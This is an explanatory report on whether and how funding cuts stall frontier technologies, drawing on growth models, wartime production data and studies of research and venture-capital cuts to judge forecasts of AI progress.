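# When a funding cut stops a frontier technology, and what that implies for forecasts of AI progress

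## What counts as withdrawing money and what counts as a halt

A frontier technology is one whose best performance is still rising, usually because governments, companies or investors pay for research and for ever larger machines. Supersonic flight was one in the 1960s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one now. Economists and historians have long studied what happens to such technologies when funding is withdrawn. The question now has practical importance for AI because many forecasts of what AI systems will do in five or ten years extend past trends and assume that funding will continue.

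Several commentators have defended that assumption. Asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, the economist Tyler Cowen answered "Not much". He granted that some of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, argued that money will not be what derails AI. Christopher Tucci, a professor at Imperial College Business School, told Fast Company that the technology would continue to advance even if the investment bubble burst. The claim may soon be tested, as Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, reported in October that investors were "pulling back funding".

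### Measuring the frontier

Whether a technology has halted depends on what one measures. A capability measure is a number that tracks the best the technology can do, such as the speed of the fastest car or the energy of the most powerful particle accelerator. A prominent example for AI is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives AI agents over a hundred software tasks and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

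The measure is an imperfect way to spot a halt. Its tasks are tidy, self-contained and mostly about software, and since May 2026 METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once the best models pass that mark, the published line could go flat while the technology keeps improving, so a second measure is useful. The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on it.

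A halt at the frontier is also different from a halt in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, gives the speed of passenger aircraft as a precedent for a stall in AI. Speeds climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, but air travel kept spreading for decades. Use can lag behind the frontier too. Medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research settings often needs three to five more years before hospitals use it widely.

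This somewhat weakens the dot-com comparison. The growth of Amazon and Google after the crash shows that people kept shopping and searching online, but it is little evidence of whether the best networks, chips or software kept improving as fast as before. Forecasts of AI capability depend on how fast the best technology improves.

### How money becomes AI capability

Money turns into AI capability through compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run models), researchers and data. The most visible expense is the training run, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text, images and other data for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for one frontier run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Researchers also need compute beforehand for experiments to find out which methods work. Tadepalli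 (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas are good, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If a company halves the compute and keeps the researchers, progress falls by about 27%; if it halves both, progress falls by half. Better methods reduce the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six each year, on estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite. Data costs money as well, because people have to collect, filter and label it. Some of the compute budget goes on running finished models for customers, which does not directly improve capability.

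### Sizes of shock, kinds of result

A funding shock is a large, unplanned fall in the money going to a technology, or in the growth of that money. It can be a plateau, where spending stops growing, a cut, where spending falls but continues, or a termination, where spending ends. The definition covers total funding from all sources, so one investor's departure is not a shock if another replaces the money. A fall in share prices is not in itself a shock either. For example, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI, lost $35 billion within two weeks in July 2026, but that loss would become a funding shock only if it led to less spending on chips, staff or data.

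A funding cut can result in a slowdown, a stall or a loss. In a slowdown, the capability measure keeps rising, but less steeply than before. In a stall, it stops rising. In a loss, it falls because nobody can reproduce the technology any longer. Loss is easy to miss because old records still stand, so detecting it means checking whether anyone could repeat them today. The danger is narrower for AI than for rockets or aircraft, because a trained model is a file and nobody can recall models already released for download. But a country or company could lose the ability to train the next one.

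There is no agreed length of time that a measure must stay flat before it counts as a stall. The technology's own earlier pace is probably the best guide. METR added new models to its chart in most months between April 2025 and May 2026, so a year without a record in AI would be remarkable. It would be normal in particle physics, where a new machine can take a decade or more to build. Cowen expects the speed of AI's advance to vary with economic and political circumstances, which in these terms amounts to allowing a mild slowdown but ruling out a stall.

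A spending plateau is harmless for some technologies, but AI is a harder case because its progress has come with spending that grew every year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If it held its budget at that level for the next five years, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, and that would still count as a plateau.

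This matters because of scaling laws. Performance tends to improve by a predictable amount each time developers multiply training compute by ten, so the next improvement of the same size takes ten times as much compute again. A constant budget cannot keep paying for tenfold increases. Total compute would still rise for a while, because chips bought in earlier years keep working and new ones give more computing per dollar, but it would rise by smaller and smaller proportions.

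*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, doubled about every seven months. The compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. The model assumes that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to fourteen months. In OpenAI's projection of its own spending, growth slows from about 2028, but spending is never cut. Under that projection, the model's forecast for when AI can complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033.

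Their result depends on the assumption that compute, not the supply of research labour, limits progress in methods. That excludes software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more compute. Forecasters disagree about how likely such acceleration is, which is one reason some expect a funding shock to have little effect and others expect a large one.

A cut raises a different problem because frontier projects can't easily be split into smaller ones. The smallest useful project is the least expensive one that can attempt the next step. Suppose the next generation of models needs $2 billion of compute for a single training run, and a developer's budget drops from $3 billion to $800 million. The developer can still improve its methods, train smaller models and serve its customers. But it cannot train a frontier model, so the cut has the same effect on the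 capability measure as a termination.

### Why a stall after a cut proves little

In many historical cases, a technology lost its funding and its capability measure flattened, but the cut did not necessarily cause the halt. Often, funders left because they saw that progress had already become slower or more expensive. In those cases, the technology might have stalled even with its full budget.

AI funding is especially vulnerable to a slowdown in technical progress. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argued that the promise of constant improvement justifies some of the investment, so the case for investing weakens if models stop getting better. It also claimed that large language models were already reaching a plateau. That claim is now out of date, since Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2's record score was higher than an earlier trend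 for such models would have predicted. The argument about investment still holds, however, and the effect can reinforce itself. In one OECD scenario presented by Bengio and colleagues, investors see lower returns, which slows the growth of compute and slows progress further.

The same confusion arises in booms, when spending is partly a response to the progress it is supposed to explain. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. When he accounts for that extra compute, AI's share falls below half.

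The shape of a progress curve can badly mislead readers about why progress paused. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* surveys several hundred graphs of technical progress for pauses followed by a rapid catch-up, then examines what caused each pause. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939 because of something outside the technology, the Second World War, which turned industry to other work. Engines kept improving in the meantime, and in 1963 a jet-engined car began two years of very fast progress.

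The graph for optical cable fits the pattern better, with a clear trend, a pause, and then a jump back to the trend. Yet nothing outside had interrupted the work. Moving between most earlier generations of cable had taken one significant change, while moving from the third to the fourth took three at once. A reader who saw only the two curves would wrongly pick cable as the interrupted technology.

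Even the land speed record is imperfect evidence about the effect of withdrawing money. The war took away factories and engineers as well as funds, and the most expensive record cars have cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. AI Impacts also had no comparison group. It searched for technologies whose progress had paused, and could not say how they would have fared without the pause.

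Better evidence comes from a cut made for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects, such as a change of government or a budget rule that hits every field alike. It also requires a comparison group of similar projects that kept their funding, with the same measure taken in both groups before and after the cut. For example, two sets of laboratories might each improve a device by 10% a year. One set loses half its funding after an election, and its improvement drops to 4% a year. The other set keeps its funding and drops to 8%, perhaps because the easy ideas have run out. The first set would probably have lost two of its six percentage points anyway, and the cut accounts for the other four. Economists call this method difference in differences. It overstates the damage to the technology as a whole if scientists who lose their jobs move to the laboratories that kept their funding, because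 the comparison group then improves as a result of the cut.

Frontier technologies rarely permit such a comparison. Researchers can compare thousands of grants or start-ups, but there was only one Apollo programme, and only a few companies train the largest AI models. The studies that best isolate the effect of money therefore tend to cover projects quite unlike those at the frontier. For the projects that most resemble frontier AI, there is usually only a single history, in which the effect of money is hard to separate from other causes.

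This report combines several kinds of evidence because each has gaps. Growth models show what follows from an assumed link between research spending and progress, but the results depend on numbers that economists can estimate only roughly. Statistical studies of research budgets and venture capital come closest to the design just described, but at a small scale. Histories of Moon flight, supersonic airliners, fusion, solar cells and chips have the right scale, but slow progress may have caused the funding cuts rather than the other way round. Research on how organisations forget explains how a stalled technology can become a lost one. AI's own history includes two funding collapses, in the mid-1970s and after 1987, when the sums involved were tiny compared with today's.

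## What models of technical progress predict after a cut

Moore's law and Wright's law predict different outcomes after a funding cut. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that chips were improving at a steady rate. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, even after a cut. Wright's law, or the experience curve, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. Under this law, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made (cumulative production) doubles. For Wright's aircraft, the fall was about 20%. If nobody pays for more units, the cost stops falling.

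Suppose a product costs $100, its cumulative production has doubled every year, and its cost has fallen by 20% with each doubling. If the boom continues for five years, Moore's law and Wright's law both predict a cost of $33. If budgets instead freeze, and factories make the same number of units each year as in the last year of the boom, cumulative production grows 3.5-fold over those five years instead of 32-fold. Moore's law still predicts $33, but Wright's law predicts $67. If production ends, Wright's law predicts that the cost stays at $100.

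### Why both rules fit the same data

Past data rarely show which rule is right. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted later costs from earlier ones, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

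Sahal explained this algebraically in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows at a rate q each year while cost falls at a rate m. Cumulative production then indicates how much time has passed, so it can replace time in Moore's law. Cost becomes proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/q, which is Wright's law. In almost all of the 62 technologies, production grew roughly exponentially, and the exponents that Nagy and colleagues measured for Wright's law were close to m/q. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two rules' forecasts also usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

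So studying a technology whose output grows steadily can't show us what would happen if the growth stopped. Nagy and colleagues point out that we can distinguish the rules only when production does not grow exponentially, and that their database has too few cases of this. A funding shock would create such a case.

Space launch offers a test of the two laws. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, compiled data on more than 4,400 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s. After the Apollo Moon programme ended, the cost rose slightly and then stayed roughly flat until the early 1990s. Moore's law doesn't predict this two-decade pause, because it assumes that costs fall steadily with time. Over the whole period, Wright's law fits only slightly better, accounting for 79%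 of the variation in cost against 74% for Moore's law.

The pause also fits Wright's law somewhat poorly, since rockets kept flying and the total payload kept growing. The mix of rockets may explain part of the pause. Before 1995, the average cost fell entirely because payload moved to cheaper types of rocket, while the cost of flying any given type rose. Retiring the giant Saturn V could therefore have kept the average from falling even if engineers were learning as fast as before.

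### A test from the Second World War

A cleaner test of whether production lowers costs needs production to rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cost. Normally, lower costs also raise production, because a cheaper product sells more. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War.

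US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the government placed orders according to the needs of the battlefield. Price was an official criterion for awarding contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 it no longer was. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Efficient firms could still hope for repeat orders, so cost probably had some influence on who made what. But most manufacturers were near full capacity, which left the government little freedom to choose the cheapest.

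Orders later levelled off and fell, so cumulative production no longer rose in step with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at about 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling throughout.

Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with a product's own cumulative production and how much with the passage of time, regardless of production. They did this separately for three datasets: 152 monthly series on the labour needed to make aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. Time accounted for about 33% of the fall in labour per unit, 60% of the fall in product costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. The published version,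 *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two influences as "roughly similar" in size.

If that split held elsewhere, a technology whose cost had been falling by 10% a year would keep getting cheaper by about 5% a year after production stopped. That is probably too optimistic for a broad funding shock, because the time trend includes every influence the data leave out, which can include research funded by others, better machines and ideas borrowed from other industries. Federal research spending grew very fast during the war, and Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research figures for individual products. They doubt that this spending drives their result, since military research mostly aimed at better weapons, which can cost more to make. Still, the half of progress that seems to come with time alone may have depended on funding elsewhere. A product keeps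 benefiting from outside research if the shock hits only that product, but a shock to a whole field may shrink the time trend as well.

The evidence also varies between products. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Mishina's 1999 study of the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down. That did not hold across the larger wartime dataset, but an average of hundreds of products may be a poor guide to any one of them.

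The study has a bigger limitation as evidence about frontier technology. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, so the study measures how cheaply people could make things they already knew how to make. A capability measure tracks what nobody could make before, which depends more on research than on production.

### The idea-production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in which technical progress depends on research. Economists call it an idea-production function, and they have applied it both to whole economies and to single technologies such as computer chips:

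dA/dt = k A^(1−b) E^c

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the research input, which could be researchers, money or compute, and the constant k sets the scale. The exponent c describes how much extra research speeds up progress at a given moment. If c is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If c is less than 1, the speed less than doubles because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how much harder it gets to improve the technology by another 1% as it advances. If b is zero, a fixed team can deliver the same percentage improvement every year, but if b is above zero, that percentage shrinks over time.

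Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

g = k E^c / A^b

For g to stay constant, E^c and A^b have to grow at the same rate. E^c grows c times as fast as E, and A^b grows b times as fast as A. The growth rate of A is therefore c/b times the growth rate of E, so steady progress requires a research input that keeps growing.

The original Moore's law depended on rising research budgets, which is easy to overlook because progress was so steady. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew 18-fold, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). If c is 1, Jones puts b at about 0.2 for chips, about 3 for the US economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

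### What happens when research input freezes

Now suppose that A is growing at a rate g when funders freeze E. The growth rate starts to fall, because A^b keeps rising while E^c stays put. To find out how fast it falls, take the rate of change of A^b, which is b A^(b−1) × dA/dt. Substituting the idea-production function for dA/dt leaves b k E^c, and that is constant if E is constant. So A^b rises in a straight line:

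A^b = A₀^b (1 + b g t)

Here A₀ is the level at the time of the freeze and t is the number of years since. The growth rate after t years is g/(1 + b g t).

Under that formula, the growth rate halves after 1/(b g) years, so a freeze slows a fast-moving technology much sooner. For chips, with growth of 35% a year and b of 0.2, halving would take about 14 years. For a technology that triples every year, with b equal to 1, it would take 11 months. Whitfill and colleagues use the same equation for AI but leave out this gradual decline, which is a reasonable simplification as long as compute is still growing quickly.

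The equation also includes both older rules as special cases. If b and c are both zero, the technology grows at a constant rate regardless of spending, as in Moore's law. If c is 1, the level of the technology depends on the total amount of research done, just as cost depends on the total number of units made in Wright's law. A 20% fall in cost with each doubling of the total corresponds to a b of about 3.

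In this example, b and c are both 1, A starts at 1, and A and E have both been tripling every year. Tripling every year is extremely fast for most technologies, but it is within the range of estimates for algorithmic progress, the improvement in AI methods.

| Research input over the next five years | A after five years |
|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 243 |
| Stays at its current level | 6.5 |
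| Halves at once, then stays there | 3.7 |
| Falls by 90% at once, then stays there | 1.5 |
| Ends | 1 |

When b and c are both 1, a constant research input adds the same amount to A every year. If A is initially tripling every year, its growth rate is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), so with E frozen, A rises from 1 by 1.1 a year and reaches 6.5 after five years. Cutting E by half or by 90% reduces the yearly gain by the same proportion.

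Most of the reduction in A comes from the plateau in spending. Freezing the budget leaves A 37 times lower than it would have been, and halving the budget as well lowers A by less than another factor of two. By the sixth year of the freeze, A is growing by 17% a year instead of tripling.

The result is quite sensitive to b, which economists find hard to measure. If b is 0.2, as for chips, freezing E leaves A at 41 after five years, but if b is 3, A reaches only 2.6. Freezing E is also a larger interruption when b is higher. With b at 0.2, E needs to grow by only 25% a year to keep A tripling each year, so freezing it is a small change. With b at 3, E would have to grow 27-fold every year.

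In this model a temporary freeze does no lasting harm, because nothing in the equation makes lost progress harder to regain. If E returned after five years to the path it would otherwise have followed, A would be back to 68% of its old trend after one more year and 89% after two. That would require raising the budget 243-fold all at once, so a real recovery would be much slower.

If research input keeps shrinking, the level of technology approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) derives this result for a falling population, which has fewer and fewer people to come up with ideas. If an economy's technology is growing by 1% a year and its population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person levels off 60% to 90% above its current level. In the tripling example, A would approach 5.9 if research input fell by 20% every year, and 2.6 if it halved every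 year. On a chart, the last part of that approach would be hard to tell from a stall.

### How far to trust the equation

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why the equation is hard to fit to data. Researchers often don't know what to count as E. For computer chess, it could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. When a field is new, the first group can grow much faster than the second. A count of programmers also misses the growth in the computing power they use for experiments.

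In practice, often no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than setting c to zero, which would mean that research input has no effect. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with Moore's and Wright's laws. If research input grows smoothly and the technology improves smoothly, the data can't show what would have happened without the money.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of research. Doubling the budget of an already large field doesn't double the research, because some of the extra money pushes up the price of scarce researchers and equipment. If half the money left AI, salaries and chip prices would probably fall, so the amount of research would fall by less than half.

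### What a true stall would need

In this model, A keeps rising after a cut of any size, as long as some research continues. Technologies do stall, though, so the equation must leave out a cause of stalling.

One candidate is the smallest useful project. The equation treats research as divisible, so that when c is 1, a tenth of the budget buys a tenth of the progress. That may be reasonable for improving a chess program, but not for building a fusion reactor. If the next step costs more than the remaining budget, the 90% cut in the table leaves A at 1 instead of 1.5. Saving up could get round this. The AI developer left with $800 million a year could still afford its $2 billion training run after two and a half years, provided that nobody took the savings away. Progress would then come in widely spaced jumps.

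Jones notes that in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, research stops when the population is too small, because there are too few customers to repay the cost of an invention. In Jones's own model, people have ideas in the course of their ordinary work, so even a small population makes some progress. Frontier machines seem closer to Romer's case, because they get built only if somebody decides they are worth the expense.

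The other candidate is loss of knowledge. In the idea-production function, A can't fall, because every discovery stays available for ever. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a growth model in which technology can depreciate, as machines do. If the depreciation rate is zero, the model reduces to a version of Jones's equation.

If technology depreciates, a large enough cut makes it decline. Suppose that in the tripling example 10% of A disappears each year, with research strong enough that A would still triple on trend. With E frozen, A would level off at about 12, where research only replaces what is lost. After a 90% cut, it would level off at 1.2. Any cut larger than about 92% would make A fall immediately, and after a 95% cut it would fall towards 0.6.

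The 10% is only an illustration. The real rate depends on how quickly people and suppliers forget, which has to be estimated from studies of factories and engineering teams. Allowing past experience to fade over time barely improved the model's fit to the wartime data. The most extreme historical case may be Tasmania, whose stock of technology declined over thousands of years. The economist Michael Kremer thought this might show that knowledge depreciates, but that such losses probably matter little for the world as a whole. A single frontier technology may be more exposed because so few people know how to build it. A cut can also cause both problems at once, because the remaining engineers have nothing to practise on when the budget is too small for the next project.

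## Statistical studies of cuts to research budgets and venture capital

Growth models need an estimate of how much progress a field loses when its funding is cut. Researchers can estimate this from a sudden cut if its cause was political and some scientists lost far more than others. The cut that began around 1970, when the military withdrew funding from universities, meets both conditions and was perhaps the largest in the history of American science.

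### The military leaves the universities

For 25 years after the Second World War, the US military funded more university research in engineering and the physical sciences than anyone else in the world. It asked few questions about the work. The physicist Robert Dicke's gravity research group often pursued a new idea first and reported the results to its funders afterwards, according to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016). Tensions over the Vietnam War ended this arrangement. The Mansfield Amendment of 1970 barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function", and Congress also cut the department's budget. Dicke's group last acknowledged Navy support in a 1972 paper.

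By the mid-1970s the department's university contracts had fallen by nearly 70% in real terms from their late-1960s peak, and they never fully recovered. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, studied what happened to the people and places that had depended on this money. Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* reprints part of their description of the method. They combined about a dozen sources, mostly for 1960 to 1990, on grants, university finances, scientists, doctorates, papers and patents. One source was a national register of scientists, which shows who had military funding in 1970, just before the cuts. They used it to measure each scientist's exposure to the cuts, then added up these measures by university and field. They then compared outcomes after 1970 for the more and less exposed, to avoid mistaking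 a general slump in physics for an effect of the cuts.

Universities and fields that had relied on the military later published less and trained fewer PhDs. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. In the fields that the military had supported, American output of papers fell relative to that of other countries, which narrowed the US lead. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, inventors across the country produced fewer patents that built on science. Fewer new PhDs also entered the defence industry, which supplies the military.

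After the cuts, science-linked defence patents in the most exposed technologies rose at first, then went into a long decline. Some of the scientists who left universities also became more likely to patent. One plausible explanation is that industry gained a batch of trained scientists while universities trained fewer new ones. A forecaster who checked the patent figures after only a few years could have concluded that the cuts had done no harm.

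Other funders also made cuts, which makes the military's share of the damage harder to isolate. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes extraordinary cuts to federal science under President Nixon, followed by a 15-year crash in American physics that was worse than the one during the Great Depression. Fields that depended on military money may also have lost the most from other agencies, in which case the comparison attributes some of the harm from those agencies' cuts to the military. The narrowing of the US lead is also hard to attribute to military cuts alone, because European and Japanese science was already catching up.

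### Sudden cuts to narrow fields

Governments sometimes defend a cut by pointing to private funding. In 2004 the US government cut the budget for university computer science at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. It gave rising corporate funding as one reason. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how much companies make up for lost federal funding.

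Their data cover every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They linked the people on those grants to tax records, patents and papers, for a sample of about 18,000 people. They then looked for narrow fields, about as broad as cardiovascular disease research, in which federal funding dropped temporarily by at least 40%. These drops came from budget decisions in Congress and seem unrelated to the fields' technological prospects, which removes the usual worry that funders left because progress had already slowed. The comparison group was researchers whose fields had no such drop.

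An affected researcher's total funding fell by 14%, much less than the 40% or more that the field lost. Researchers who had recently won a grant were temporarily protected, and in fields that attract any private money, private funding rose by 29%. Publications fell by about 15%, almost exactly in proportion to the researcher's funding. If papers measured progress well, the exponent c in the idea-production function would be close to 1.

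But the number of papers is a rough measure of the knowledge lost. The papers that disappeared tended to be more basic, more cited and in better journals, so the loss was probably greater than 15%. On the other hand, companies usually claim broad rights over research they pay for, so researchers may have done some of the work behind the missing papers but been unable to publish it.

The cuts affected other kinds of output very differently. A researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80%, with the strongest effect among graduate students and postdocs. The chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, which would make the cuts look helpful if only patents were counted, but the extra patents drew fewer citations and had narrower uses. When a private firm owned the patent, it had also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected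 by chance.

The federal money came back to these fields, but the loss to individual researchers lasted. This is a reason to doubt the growth model's prediction that a temporary freeze does no permanent harm. The model's idea-production function treats research input as a single quantity that can return to its old level immediately, but a postdoc who missed a grant and took another job may never return to research.

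Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* that each additional government-funded doctoral student leads to roughly one additional PhD graduate. This suggests that companies and foundations would not have paid for most of these students otherwise.

### What a smaller NIH would have left unfunded

Both comparisons above follow researchers forward from a cut. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study that works backwards from successful inventions. In 2025, he and the economists Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined a proposal to cut the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, by 40%. They collected reviewers' scores for grants awarded between 1980 and 2007 and treated the lowest-scoring 40% as those a smaller NIH would not have made. Then they looked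 for links between those grants and new drugs approved this century.

Fourteen drugs have patents that directly acknowledge support from one of the grants at risk. More than half of the drugs have patents that cite at least one paper funded by such a grant. The economists found no evidence that work with these links was of lower quality than work without them.

The count ranges from fourteen drugs to more than half of all drugs, depending on how a link between a grant and a drug is defined. An acknowledgement in a patent is strong evidence that the grant helped pay for the invention, whereas a cited paper may have been essential to the inventors or one of dozens they mentioned for background. The smaller figure is closer to a count of direct contributions, and the larger one is an upper limit on how many drugs the cut could have affected through cited papers. Neither figure measures how many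 drugs patients would have gone without, because another laboratory might have made the same discovery a few years later.

The study probably understates one kind of damage. It assumes that a 40% cut would have removed the lowest-scoring grants and left all other research unchanged, but a cut that size would also have discouraged some good scientists from applying for grants or entering the field.

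### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration's cuts to research funding give economists a new case to study. In early 2025 the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), affecting about 3,800 projects. It then proposed cutting the NIH budget by 39% and the NSF budget by 55% for fiscal year 2026. Congress largely refused, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, but for 2027 the administration has again proposed cutting the NSF budget by 55%, and the NIH budget by 13%.

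Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) note in *Before the Exodus?* that NIH spending had largely caught up by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, but that the agency funded about 3,500 fewer grants than in an average year of the previous decade. One cause was a rule that made agencies pay for multiyear grants in full at the start.

A simple example shows how strong that effect can be. An agency spends $1 billion a year on 1,000 five-year grants, each costing $1 million a year, and starts 200 new ones annually. Under the old rule, the 800 continuing grants take $800 million and the remaining $200 million pays for the 200 new ones. If the agency has to pay all five years of each new grant at once, that $200 million covers only 40, so new starts fall by 80% in the first year. The real fall was smaller, but new grants can drop sharply even when the total budget stays the same.

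Azoulay and colleagues also surveyed young biomedical scientists in March 2025. Barely half of the 916 who replied said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The economists drew the sample from an existing project on how laboratories are run, so they did not select people with a grievance. But only 8.3% of those invited gave complete answers, and unhappy scientists may have been more likely to reply. Also, not everyone who plans to leave does so.

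More than 50 leading research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Research Universities Are Admitting Fewer PhDs, a Bad Sign For Science*. The newspaper attributes the drop partly to unpredictable federal funding. Its October investigation, which Nidever (2026) reposted as *How Trump Is Dismantling America’s Scientific Research Machine*, found that the Energy Department had lost more than 1,000 scientists and technical staff.

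These are early losses of people, and their effect on research will come later. A student who does not start a doctorate in 2026 would have finished it in about 2032. The university association AAU quotes the survey's warning that companies expect to hire today's wavering students and postdocs within two to five years.

### Venture capital in downturns

Start-ups depend on venture capital funds, which can change their funding decisions much faster than Congress can. These funds buy shares in a series of rounds, each of which pays for perhaps a year or two of work. A company that cannot raise its next round usually has to shrink, sell itself or close.

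In *Financial Distancing* (2020), Howell, Lerner, Nanda and colleagues found that early-stage venture investment in the United States fell by 38% in the first two months after the COVID-19 pandemic arrived, while late-stage investment changed little. Early-stage investment had also been more sensitive than late-stage investment to recessions between 1976 and 2017. Patents that venture-backed companies filed during recessions attracted fewer citations, were less original and drew less on fundamental science. The difference was greater for companies whose backers specialised in early-stage investment.

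Customers also buy less in a recession, however, which gives a young company good reason to postpone an ambitious product and sell a simpler one. The weaker patents may partly reflect that choice, so the study isolates the effect of funding less well than the work on federal cuts does.

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) studies the same swings by looking at what kind of company investors back when money is plentiful. Start-ups that raised their first round in a hot market were more likely to go bankrupt than those that raised it in a cold one. But those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading, and they had more patents and more citations to them. Investors in a boom seem to have taken bigger risks on more novel ideas, and even the most experienced investors did so. Lower standards alone would explain the bankruptcies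 but not the better patents.

Investors may put more money into venture capital because good ideas have appeared. To separate this from the effect of the money itself, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums flowing into buyout funds, which purchase mature companies. Pension funds and other institutions tend to raise or lower their allocations to buyouts and venture capital together, but a new idea for a start-up should have little influence on the money going into buyouts. The results suggested that abundant capital itself led investors to back more novel companies.

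The rounds help explain why. An experimental company will probably need more money before anyone can tell whether its idea works. If an investor fears that nobody will fund the next round, the experiment is a bad investment even if the idea is good. A safer company that will soon have revenue faces less of this risk. So when money is scarce, the most uncertain projects lose proportionally more funding, much as the university cuts removed more of the basic research. A 38% fall in early-stage investment may therefore eliminate more than 38% of the experiments, though no one has measured that proportion directly.

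### How large the losses are and when they arrive

Whether output falls by a larger or smaller percentage than funding depends on which output is measured. Among university researchers, the number of papers fell by about the same percentage as a researcher's total funding, and the number of high-tech start-ups fell by several times that percentage. Doctorates rise roughly one for one with the number of students the government pays for. The military's 70% cut is harder to compare with these figures because the Pentagon was one of several sponsors, so universities lost a smaller share of their total income.

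Cuts to a whole field at once may do more harm than the average study suggests. When funding for one narrow area drops, its researchers can apply to neighbouring programmes or find a company to support them, but when the whole field is cut, they all compete for the same remaining money. Studies can also overstate the harm if displaced scientists move to the comparison group's laboratories and raise its output.

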